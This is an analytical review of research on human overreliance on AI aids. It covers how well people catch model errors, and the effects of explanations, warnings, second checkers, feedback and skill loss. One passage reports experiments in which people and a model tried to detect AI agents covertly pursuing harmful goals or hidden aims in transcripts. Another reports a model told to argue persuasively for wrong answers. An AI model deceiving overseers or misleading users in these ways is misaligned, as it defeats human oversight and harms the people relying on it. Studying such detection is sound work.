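When a question is hard enough, people may be unable to judge a model's answer even with plenty of time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions that included graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long reading passages, web searches and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They compared answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with answers from 420 non-expert online workers. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 69% of the time and people were right 50% of the time, even when the researchers took the most common of several people's answers.

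People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Handing exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. In practice, the researchers had to choose which questions to hand over based on how confident the model and the people were. The best method raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952.

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with 122 questions for which the model's confidence was lowest. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those for which its confidence was low. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

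| | 46 questions the model got right | 76 questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two model answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People who answered subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The model's answers clearly helped people on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, 61% of responses adopted one of its suggestions, and only 22% of those responses were correct. Some were correct because the model's second suggestion could be right even when its main answer was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe people's use of the suggestions on these questions as overreliance.

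People got 81% of these answers wrong even without help, compared with 75% when they saw the suggestions. That improvement could be due to chance, but the results make a large harmful effect unlikely. People who adopted a wrong suggestion failed to correct the model, but most of them would probably have given a different wrong answer without it.

Xu and colleagues describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer to each subtask. This contradicts their argument that subtasks carry less risk of overreliance because people answer them without seeing the model's answers. People were about as accurate with subtasks as without help on questions the model got wrong, so the subtasks didn't help them catch its mistakes.

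The overall figures combine very different results for different kinds of question. With subtasks, the share of questions for which the most common answer was correct rose from 38% to 63% on long reading passages and from 45% to 55% on web searches, but fell from 50% to 8% on graduate-level science questions. There were only 12 to 20 questions of each kind. Still, it makes sense that splitting a question helps when people can settle each part separately, such as by looking up one fact at a time.

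With subtasks, none of the 17 final answers about the transcripts of possible deception was right. The model had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question of whether the AI was deceiving anyone. For a conversation about gardening, for example, people got subtasks about gardening.

Even without subtasks, people found some of this deception very hard to spot. In one set of transcripts, agents carried out an ordinary task, such as booking travel, and sometimes secretly pursued a harmful one too. People correctly judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious in 42% of the test transcripts, and the model did so in 58%. About two thirds of the transcripts in the full set involved successful deception, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would probably have been right more often than either.

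Part of the problem may be how the researchers labeled the transcripts. They counted a transcript as harmless if the agent hadn't completed the harmful task, so the harmless transcripts could include failed attempts. A person who called a failed attempt suspicious would have been right, but the researchers would have marked them wrong.

People did better at noticing familiar kinds of manipulation. In another set of transcripts, in which an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden goal, people recognised attempts to get a researcher's email address that the model had missed, while the model recognised suspicious links that people had missed. Each could therefore have caught some of the other's errors. But the model's confidence was no help in finding the transcripts it had misjudged, because across all three sets of deception transcripts combined, it was about as confident when it was wrong as when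 it was right.

Researchers could score the answers to all of these questions, if imperfectly. But people also ask language models whether to leave a partner, how to end a novel, or what they owe an ageing parent. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that research on overreliance has concentrated on subjects with established standards, such as medicine and programming, and that overreliance is harder to detect without such standards. A researcher can't plant a known mistake in advice about a marriage unless people agree on what counts as a mistake, so nobody can calculate a detection rate for much of what people ask these models.

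## Whether explanations, warnings and second checkers help

The new display for Magentic-UI didn't help people catch more of the agent's mistakes. Designers and employers have tried many other aids, including explanations, warnings and second checkers. These are hard to evaluate because a person who becomes more suspicious of everything will also catch more errors.

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and people accept 90% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong output always fixes it and rejecting a right one always spoils it, the finished work has 18 errors per 100 outputs. Now suppose a warning lowers acceptance to 85% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The detection rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the finished work has 20 errors per 100 outputs, because people fix two more wrong outputs and spoil four more right ones.

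### Explanations

Many aids explain how they reached an answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people rely on an aid appropriately only if it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted route through a maze lets them do so, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors behind a prediction usually doesn't, because an aid can list factors for a wrong prediction as well as for a correct one.

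Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this type of explanation on 200 people. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI model suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI.

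On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with wrong suggestions less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights seemed to increase agreement slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's reasoning with. Someone who can already tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the highlighted words are a poor reason to say "professor".

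The evidence for this pattern is only moderate. The pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy. The researchers also compared each group with answers participants had given when classifying biographies without the AI, and found no clear difference at any level of difficulty. They analysed only the wrong suggestions, so the highlights may also have made people reject more of the right ones.

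In the maze experiments, by contrast, highlighting helped on the largest mazes. The results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one certain answer, and a highlighted route saves most of that work. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and highlighting words in it doesn't show whether it describes a physician or a surgeon.

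### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a language model's explanations help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater first judges an answer without the explanation. The same rater, or another one, then judges it with the explanation. The first verdicts sort the answers into four groups, and the measure averages the share of correct second verdicts across the groups:

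$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

"Positive" means that the rater accepted the answer, so a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that the rater accepted at first. The table shows the formula worked out for two models answering school arithmetic problems, the small Llama3.1-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

| Answer and first verdict | Correct second verdicts, Llama3.1-8B | Correct second verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 |
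|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted at first (FP) | 59.5% | 7.3% |
| Wrong, rejected at first (TN) | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Right, rejected at first (FN) | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Right, accepted at first (TP) | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Average (v_bal) | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Share of problems the model got right | 77.9% | 95.9% |

A rater who accepted every answer would judge 95.9% of DeepSeek-V3's answers correctly but would get a v_bal of only 0.5, with 0% in the top two rows and 100% in the next two. A rater who ignored the explanations and repeated every first verdict would also get 0.5.

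A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanations helped. If a rater is right 80% of the time and makes a fresh judgment each time, v_bal will be 0.8 even if the explanations are blank. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for showing that any of them work.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of only four out of 152 judgments in each condition. The students had passed a maths test and could evidently solve many of the problems themselves, so the explanations had little to add. The overall figures don't show whether explanations changed how many wrong answers the students accepted.

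The remaining results come from AI raters, which agreed moderately well with the students. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. One exception was Llama4-Maverick on the competition maths problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest v_bal of the seven models.

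Zhu and colleagues conclude that current training makes models more persuasive as they become more capable. But stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions, where raters would find errors harder to spot even if the explanations were equally good. Sorting answers by the first verdict only partly corrects for this, because questions within each group still vary in difficulty. A fairer test would compare different models' wrong answers to the same questions.

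The researchers also followed two small models through four stages of training. They describe v_bal as changing little, but in their detailed results it rose by 5 to 13 percentage points between the first and last stages in all eight comparisons. Nearly all of the rise came from raters recognising right answers much more often. The change in the share of wrong answers they caught ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3.

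### AI critics

An AI system can also point out errors in another system's work to the person checking it. Two methods that Zhu and colleagues tested work roughly like this. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares an answer with other attempts at the same question, then rewrites the explanation to show where the answers disagree. In "oracle-rephrase", a stronger model checks each claim in the explanation, and notes in the text mark those it judged wrong or couldn't verify.

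Reflect-and-rephrase raised v_bal on maths problems by 2 to 8 points for all three models tested. It did not consistently help on factual questions, and it lowered one model's score on one set of them by 7 points. Oracle-rephrase raised v_bal on factual questions by 3 to 9 points.

The table compares reflect-and-rephrase with three methods that changed only the style of the explanation. It gives the average change, in percentage points, for Llama3.1-8B on the competition maths problems.

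| How the explanation changed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| More formal | +7 | −1 |
| Numbered steps | +6 | −4 |
| Shorter and simpler | +6 | −5 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +11 | −3 |

Simpler explanations mostly made raters reject more answers, both right and wrong. Reflect-and-rephrase did make raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also led them to reject some more right answers. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, these changes do more good than harm only when more than about 23% of the answers are wrong. Llama3.1-8B got more than half of these problems wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would increase the number of right answers rejected by more than they reduced the number of wrong answers accepted.

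Both methods improved the explanations by adding information from elsewhere. Their value depends on how independent that information is. If the other attempts contain the same mistake, comparing them won't expose it. Oracle-rephrase needs a stronger model to check the claims, and anyone with access to that model could ask it the original question instead.

It is also unclear whether people would benefit as much as the AI raters did. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which clearer formatting helped people find errors, although it gave the AI raters no consistent benefit. One possible reason is that a clear layout saves people effort, and effort is less of a constraint for a language model.

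### Confidence figures

A confidence figure can help people decide which outputs to check, if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. It is right in 95% of the two thirds of cases where it shows high confidence, and in 50% of the third where it shows low confidence. About five sixths of its errors then fall in the low-confidence third. Someone with time to check only a third of the outputs could examine most of the errors by choosing those cases, but would examine only about a third of the errors by choosing at random.

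In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment (2006), instructor pilots had no way to confirm where the ice was. Confidence figures therefore gave them evidence they couldn't get elsewhere, and helped them avoid stalls. Such figures are one of the few kinds of help that can work when no decisive check exists.

Warnings based on an aid's confidence are useless or harmful when that confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as with the X-ray software that gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could give useful warnings. They ranked each model's answers by three measures of its confidence and rewrote the explanations for the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the models' confidence had tracked their accuracy, v_bal should have been highest when only some of the explanations sounded uncertain. In most cases it was highest when either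 all or none of them did, and the improvement was usually less than 2 points.

### Warnings and instructions

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on a task that people could easily do without help. Participants looked at pictures of made-up tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a fictional disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them. All ten had the same 60–40 mix of colours, so the table also gives error rates for samples with the reverse mix, on which the AI's advice was right.

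| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the reverse mix, when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| | Nothing about errors | 29% | 5% |
| 2 (198 people) | A general warning that AI can be biased or wrong | 17% | 6% |
| | Nothing about errors | 30% | 6% |
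| 3 (243 people) | The same general warning | 32% | 5% |
| | Nothing about errors | 35% | 3% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, warnings helped people reject wrong advice without clearly making them reject more correct advice. Being told that 20% of recommendations were wrong seems to have made people both better at spotting wrong advice (sensitivity rose from about 2.2 to 2.6) and readier to reject advice in general (the criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). These signal detection estimates are rough because participants differed greatly.

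The difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance, so the results don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that organisations should emphasise an AI system's error rate rather than its accuracy. Participants who read the accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who read the error rate and 22% among those who read neither. The true figure was 17%, so those who read neither gave the closest estimate, but they also followed the most bad advice.

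The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but it barely helped while people were using the AI. Across both experiments, people made errors on about 24% of the samples with wrong advice if they had read the warning and 32% if they hadn't. Both figures are far above the 4% for people working alone, who only needed to look at the colours. A warning presumably helps even less when people can't settle the question by looking again.

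In the hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!*, some participants read that similar systems had made errors and that they needed to check all the relevant information. On the first of two tasks, they opened an average of 15 pages of candidate details, compared with 8 for the control group. But their choices did not clearly improve. They picked an average of 4.4 of the five suitable candidates on each task, while the control group picked 4.1 on the first and 4.5 on the second. Most people did well in either group, so there was little room to improve.

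The participants who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7). This is understandable, since they had put in more work. But an employer who asked them whether the warning had helped would have got a misleading answer.

Skitka tested more specific guidance in the flight simulator where students had followed an automated aid's wrong instructions despite accurate gauges. Half of the 96 crews had one student and half had two. A third of the crews learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, a third that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, these groups followed 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, respectively.

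Teaching students about the errors seems to have helped them resist wrong instructions. Skitka reports that it worked better than both other approaches, but scores varied so much within each group that its advantage over simply telling students that they must verify could be due to chance. The teaching made no clear difference to how many unannounced events students missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no clear effect on either kind of error, perhaps because a prompt that appears every time doesn't help people decide which instructions to doubt.

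### Accountability

People might check more carefully if they expect to be held responsible for the result. *Check the box!* cites earlier flight simulations by Skitka's group, in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The hiring experiment found no similar benefit. Some participants read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group did, but they showed no clear increase in checking and didn't choose better candidates.

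One explanation is that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so an extra reminder adds little. *Check the box!* also cites research in which people did better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for how it turned out. This is plausible for decisions that are hard to verify. For example, a recruiter can show that they read every application, but not that a rejected candidate would have done the job badly.

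Accountability could also lead people to reject too many or too few outputs, depending on which mistakes their employer notices. For example, a recruiter who has to justify every departure from the software's ranking has a reason to follow the ranking even when it looks wrong.

### Second checkers

Two people who check independently should do better than one. The checker in the first signal detection example caught 70% of wrong outputs and flagged 10% of right ones. If a second person has the same rates and either of them can flag an output, together they catch 91% of wrong outputs and flag 19% of right ones. Sensitivity rises from 1.8 for one checker to 2.2 for the pair, so the pair is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones as well as more likely to flag an output.

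This benefit disappears if each person puts in less effort because they rely on the other, which psychologists call social loafing. If having a colleague lowers each person's detection rate from 70% to 45%, the pair catches about 70% of errors, no more than one person working alone.

In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for social loafing among 36 people doing simulated work in a chemical plant's control room. Participants did three tasks at once, one of which was to check a highly reliable automated process. Some worked alone, while others were told that a crewmate was also monitoring the process and that they shared responsibility for its safety. Those with a crewmate checked the process less often. The combined number of checks by both people wasn't significantly different from the number by one person working alone.

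A second person may still help, because an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The experiment also counted checks rather than errors caught, and the same number of checks might catch more errors if two people notice different things.

In Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, the second student had to help watch the map and gauges while solving multiplication problems. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't flag, or about 31%, and crew size made no clear difference. If someone working alone misses 31% of events, two people watching independently should miss about 10%. A difference that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews of each size.

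The second student also didn't help crews resist wrong instructions. Social loafing may explain both results, but the multiplication problems may also have taken up too much of that student's attention. The first student pressed all the buttons, so a second student who noticed a problem had to speak up quickly. A related study at NASA found that professional pilots made the same kinds of error when flying in pairs, but it didn't test pilots flying alone for comparison.

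### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that try to make people think for themselves by having them wait for the aid's advice or give their own answer first. The best-known study of them is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to Zhu and colleagues, research shows that these procedures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People accept bad advice less often, but they don't get better at choosing when to follow the aid, so the finished work may be no more accurate.

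Answering first may have other benefits. *Check the box!* cites an experiment in which people who examined job candidates before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their abilities than people who saw the ranking first. This doesn't show that their decisions were better.

More practically, disagreements between the person and the aid show where a further check is worthwhile. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an aid answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 26. The aid will make ten mistakes, eight of them on questions where the two disagree. If someone can look up the answers to those 26, only two errors will remain, compared with ten for the aid alone.

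If nobody can look up the correct answer, the person has to choose between their own answer and the aid's. The aid is right on 18 of the 26 questions and the person is right on the other eight. Unless the person can tell which eight those are, they will do best by always accepting the aid's answer, and answering first will have taken extra time without preventing any errors.

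## What people learn when feedback is delayed or missing

People who can't look up the answer need to know which kinds of cases an aid tends to get wrong if they are to do better than always accepting its advice. They mostly learn this from how past cases turned out. They can also learn from those outcomes how often the aid is right and how good their own judgment is. A doctor who overrules an aid relies on their own judgment instead, so they need to know their own record as well as the aid's.

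How much people learn depends on which outcomes they see and how soon.

| Feedback | Example | What the checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A pilot follows an aid's advice about icing and the aircraft stalls within seconds | That the advice was wrong, while the details are still fresh |
| Delayed | A woman whose mammogram looked clear develops breast cancer a year later | That the software and the radiologist may have missed something, if anyone tells the radiologist |
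| Selective | Doctors biopsy only the patients whose scans the software flagged | How many flags were false alarms, but not how many cancers the software left unflagged |
| Absent | An emergency doctor sends a patient home on an aid's advice and never hears about them again | Nothing from this case |

Delayed feedback is often sparse and ambiguous too. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight patients whose cancers turned up between screenings, at the rate found in the AI-supported half of the MASAI trial. Some of those cancers would have been invisible on the original images, so the radiologist would still have to work out whether anyone had made a mistake.

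Immediate feedback can also mislead people when errors are rare. In the visual search experiments, people who got feedback after every image were even more reluctant to report rare targets.

### When doctors follow up only the flagged cases

Suppose an aid reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 show cancer. It flags 60 scans, and 40 of those show cancer. Doctors biopsy only the flagged patients.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
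|---|---|---|
| Flagged and biopsied | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 10 | 930 |

The person reading the scans gets results only for the flagged scans in the top row. They see that two thirds of the flags were right and that 20 were false alarms, but they see none of the 10 misses, which are the more dangerous errors.

Aids with very different detection rates could produce the same 60 results. If 100 of the scans had shown cancer, the aid would have missed 60 cancers instead of 10, and its detection rate would have been 40% instead of 80%, but the reader would have received the same biopsy reports.

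The errors that the reader sees also suggest the wrong remedy. Someone who sees only false alarms will probably conclude that the aid flags too many scans. Suppose the hospital makes the aid stricter, so that it flags 35 scans, 30 of which show cancer. The share of correct flags rises from 67% to 86%, so the aid appears to have improved, but it now misses 20 cancers.

Readers get equally poor feedback on their own decisions. If a reader dismisses 15 of the original 60 flags without a biopsy, nobody finds out soon whether those patients had cancer. A reader who dismissed 15 flags at random would miss about ten cancers, but two thirds of the remaining biopsies would still find cancer.

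In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth used this kind of feedback to explain why people stay confident in poor judgment. People tend to count the times they were right and rarely look for cases that could prove them wrong, and their own decisions often prevent them from seeing those cases. If successes raise confidence and failures lower it, people who see more successes than failures will tend to grow more confident with experience, whether or not their judgment improves. After 10,000 scans, the reader in the example has seen 400 correct flags and 200 false alarms, but none of the 100 misses.

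The successes people see may also have little to do with skill. Suppose 70 out of 100 applicants would do a job well, and an employer hires 20 of them at random. About 14 will do well, and the employer may conclude that they judge people well. If training the new hires raises that number to 17, the employer's judgment will look even better. The employer will never see that about 56 of the rejected applicants would also have done well.

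Cancer is different because it is rare. Flags placed at random would be right only 5% of the time, so a rate of 67% shows that the aid can recognise cancer, though not how many cancers it misses.

Acting on an aid's advice can also change the outcome. If software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor gives antibiotics straight away, the patient may never become seriously ill. The doctor then can't tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false.

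Clinicians used a sepsis model for a long time without recognising how badly it performed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The review argues that clinicians couldn't have judged this because they see alerts one patient at a time. This explanation is more convincing for the misses than for the false alarms. A doctor would probably notice that seven out of eight alerts were wrong, but would have less reason to count the sepsis patients who had no alert.

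### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works well. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when intuition can be trusted. They concluded that it depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick and clear feedback. They also concluded that a person's confidence in a judgment is not reliable evidence that it is correct.

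An anaesthetist sees a patient's blood pressure respond within minutes of giving a drug, and has seen this thousands of times, so their sense that an aid has suggested the wrong dose deserves some weight. The scan reader has had good feedback on flagged scans but very little on unflagged ones, so their feeling that a flagged spot is harmless may deserve more trust than their feeling that an unflagged scan is clear, even if they are equally confident of both.

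Feedback helps much less when outcomes are hard to predict. A judge could learn whether each released defendant was later arrested and still predict the next case poorly, because an arrest depends so much on events after release.

The same conditions apply to a checker's intuition about the aid. People can learn an aid's weaknesses only if it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. A software update may remove the mistakes they have learned to look for and introduce others.

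### A consistently wrong adviser

Some experiments have removed feedback completely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 difficult two-choice questions, half of them about physics. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. On the first four, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers told some students the correct answer after each conversation and gave the others no feedback.

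The table shows how often the model persuaded students on the fifth question. It leaves out the students in the third experiment who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
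| 3 | One the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | The same | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not.

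Feedback helped a great deal, but most students still followed the model on a question they were unsure about, even after watching it get four answers wrong.

Students who received no feedback had some idea that the always-wrong model was worse. They rated how often it said incorrect things at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right model, but this didn't change how readily they followed it. Their trust seems to have been high from the start. With feedback, trust fell as students learned of errors, which fits Reichenbach and colleagues' finding that an aid's failures affect trust more than its successes do.

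The conditions were extreme, since few real advisers are always wrong and told to be as persuasive as possible, and few real users learn the truth within a minute or two.

The design also removed a clue that people normally have, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. For the first four questions, the researchers chose two that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. The model therefore agreed with every student on two questions and disagreed on two, whether it was always right or always wrong. Outside the laboratory, people are usually right more than half the time about things they feel sure of, so an adviser who was always wrong would keep contradicting them.

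### Judging an aid by whether it agrees

People do use this clue. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Most people in a pilot study had answered the first 20 cases confidently and in the same way, though not always correctly. The workers also saw a model's prediction for each case. Depending on the group, the model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but it was right 70% of the time in every group. Nobody received feedback.

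All three groups then saw identical predictions for ten cases that people found hard. Participants whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to follow it, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they thought it had been more accurate.

Like the radiographers who misread X-rays, people who are wrong themselves will count a correct answer against the aid. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability q, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

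$$A = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

If the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 90%, the two agree on 66% of cases. A person who assumed they were always right would therefore estimate the aid's accuracy at 66%. Overconfident people will underrate good aids in this way.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. The model that matched the majority on all 20 cases was wrong on the same six as the majority, so people who felt sure of the majority's answers had no reason to doubt the model. The same could happen to a radiologist using software trained on other radiologists' diagnoses, because the software may have learned their mistakes.

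Judging an aid by agreement also fails when its accuracy differs between easy and hard cases. People feel sure mainly about easy cases, so they test the aid on those. If it is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, people will learn to trust it on the easy cases, where they hardly need it, and then rely on it too much on the hard ones.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference.

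If anything, people relied less on an 80% accurate model when it had agreed with them more often, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been reasonable, because someone who agreed with the model on half of the cases could have been right on at most 70% of them, while someone who agreed with it on 80% could have been right on all of them.

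However, a model that gets 16 out of 20 answers right could have a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%. That score also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong.

A third experiment, again without feedback, suggests that novices may be especially prone to relying too much on a model. People who had agreed with the model mostly on cases they felt sure about relied on it less if it had also contradicted them on such cases, but these contradictions made no clear difference to people who had agreed with it mostly on cases they were unsure about. This result is less secure than the first two because Lu and Yin excluded about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

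In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect of agreement. In their experiment, 493 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. An algorithm's predictions matched each person's on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Without feedback, people relied on the algorithm slightly more when it had agreed with them on five cases than on one, but agreement on nine had no clear effect.

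Two differences in design help reconcile the studies. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard ones, where disagreement is much weaker evidence against the algorithm. The latter study's participants also saw the algorithm's estimated probabilities and knew that these were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often people were arrested again. They therefore had less need to judge the algorithm by whether it agreed with them.

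Agreement with the algorithm made people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they had no feedback. Moving from one agreement to five raised their confidence by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. People were right on only 45% of these cases, so agreement often made them more confident in wrong answers.

People who learned the outcomes relied on the algorithm less. This may have been sensible, because the researchers had picked hard cases on which two algorithms disagreed, and the predictions people saw were right only about half the time.

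### Mistakes on easy tasks

Without feedback, people can still catch an aid's mistakes on tasks they find easy. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) tested how such mistakes affect trust by having participants search for targets with an aid that missed some of them. When the aid missed easy targets, participants trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult targets, and performed worse overall than when it missed only difficult ones.

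Many automated aids can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones. A language model, for example, may miscount the letters in a word and still summarise a long report well. People who fail at easy tasks usually fail at hard ones too, so it may be reasonable to distrust a colleague who can't see something obvious.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same pattern with a modern AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

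| Error rate | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors. But those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who saw them on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The studies may have reached different results because people found out about the errors in different ways. A person who misses a difficult target may not realise that the aid missed it too, whereas the aid's miss on an easy target is obvious. Anthis and colleagues showed participants every result and then a summary, so failures on hard diagrams were just as visible as failures on easy ones. Participants also hadn't drawn the diagrams themselves, so they may have had little sense of how easy the simple ones were.

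People may also have learned something that the average bid doesn't show. Someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams might reasonably bid less on easy ones and more on hard ones, leaving the average unchanged.

Easy errors lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is slightly more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors also reduced bids more than five hard ones. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it would make sense if people who follow AI have come to expect odd failures.

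The bids suggest that people learned less from the error rate than they could have. If participants cared only about their average winnings, bids of 27 and 21 cents imply that they expected the tool to succeed 54% and 42% of the time. Those expectations differ by only 12 percentage points, although the tool's success rate had differed by 40 points between the two groups. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

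### Loss of unaided skill

Using an aid may also weaken the skill people need to check its output. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases for direct evidence of this among doctors and found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

The study concerned colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths during the procedure. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

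The software may not have caused the decline. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use it, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier in those months. The study also can't show whether the decline lasted, or whether it happens in other kinds of work.

Even if the software did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, reminding them to search might be enough, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

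Patients could still be better off overall. In two randomised trials described in the review, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If the detection rate rises by about 9 to 14 points with the software and falls by six without it, doctors would need to use the software in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures for overall detection to improve. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and the benefit might shrink if doctors' own skill declined. The trials didn't measure whether fewer people got cancer.

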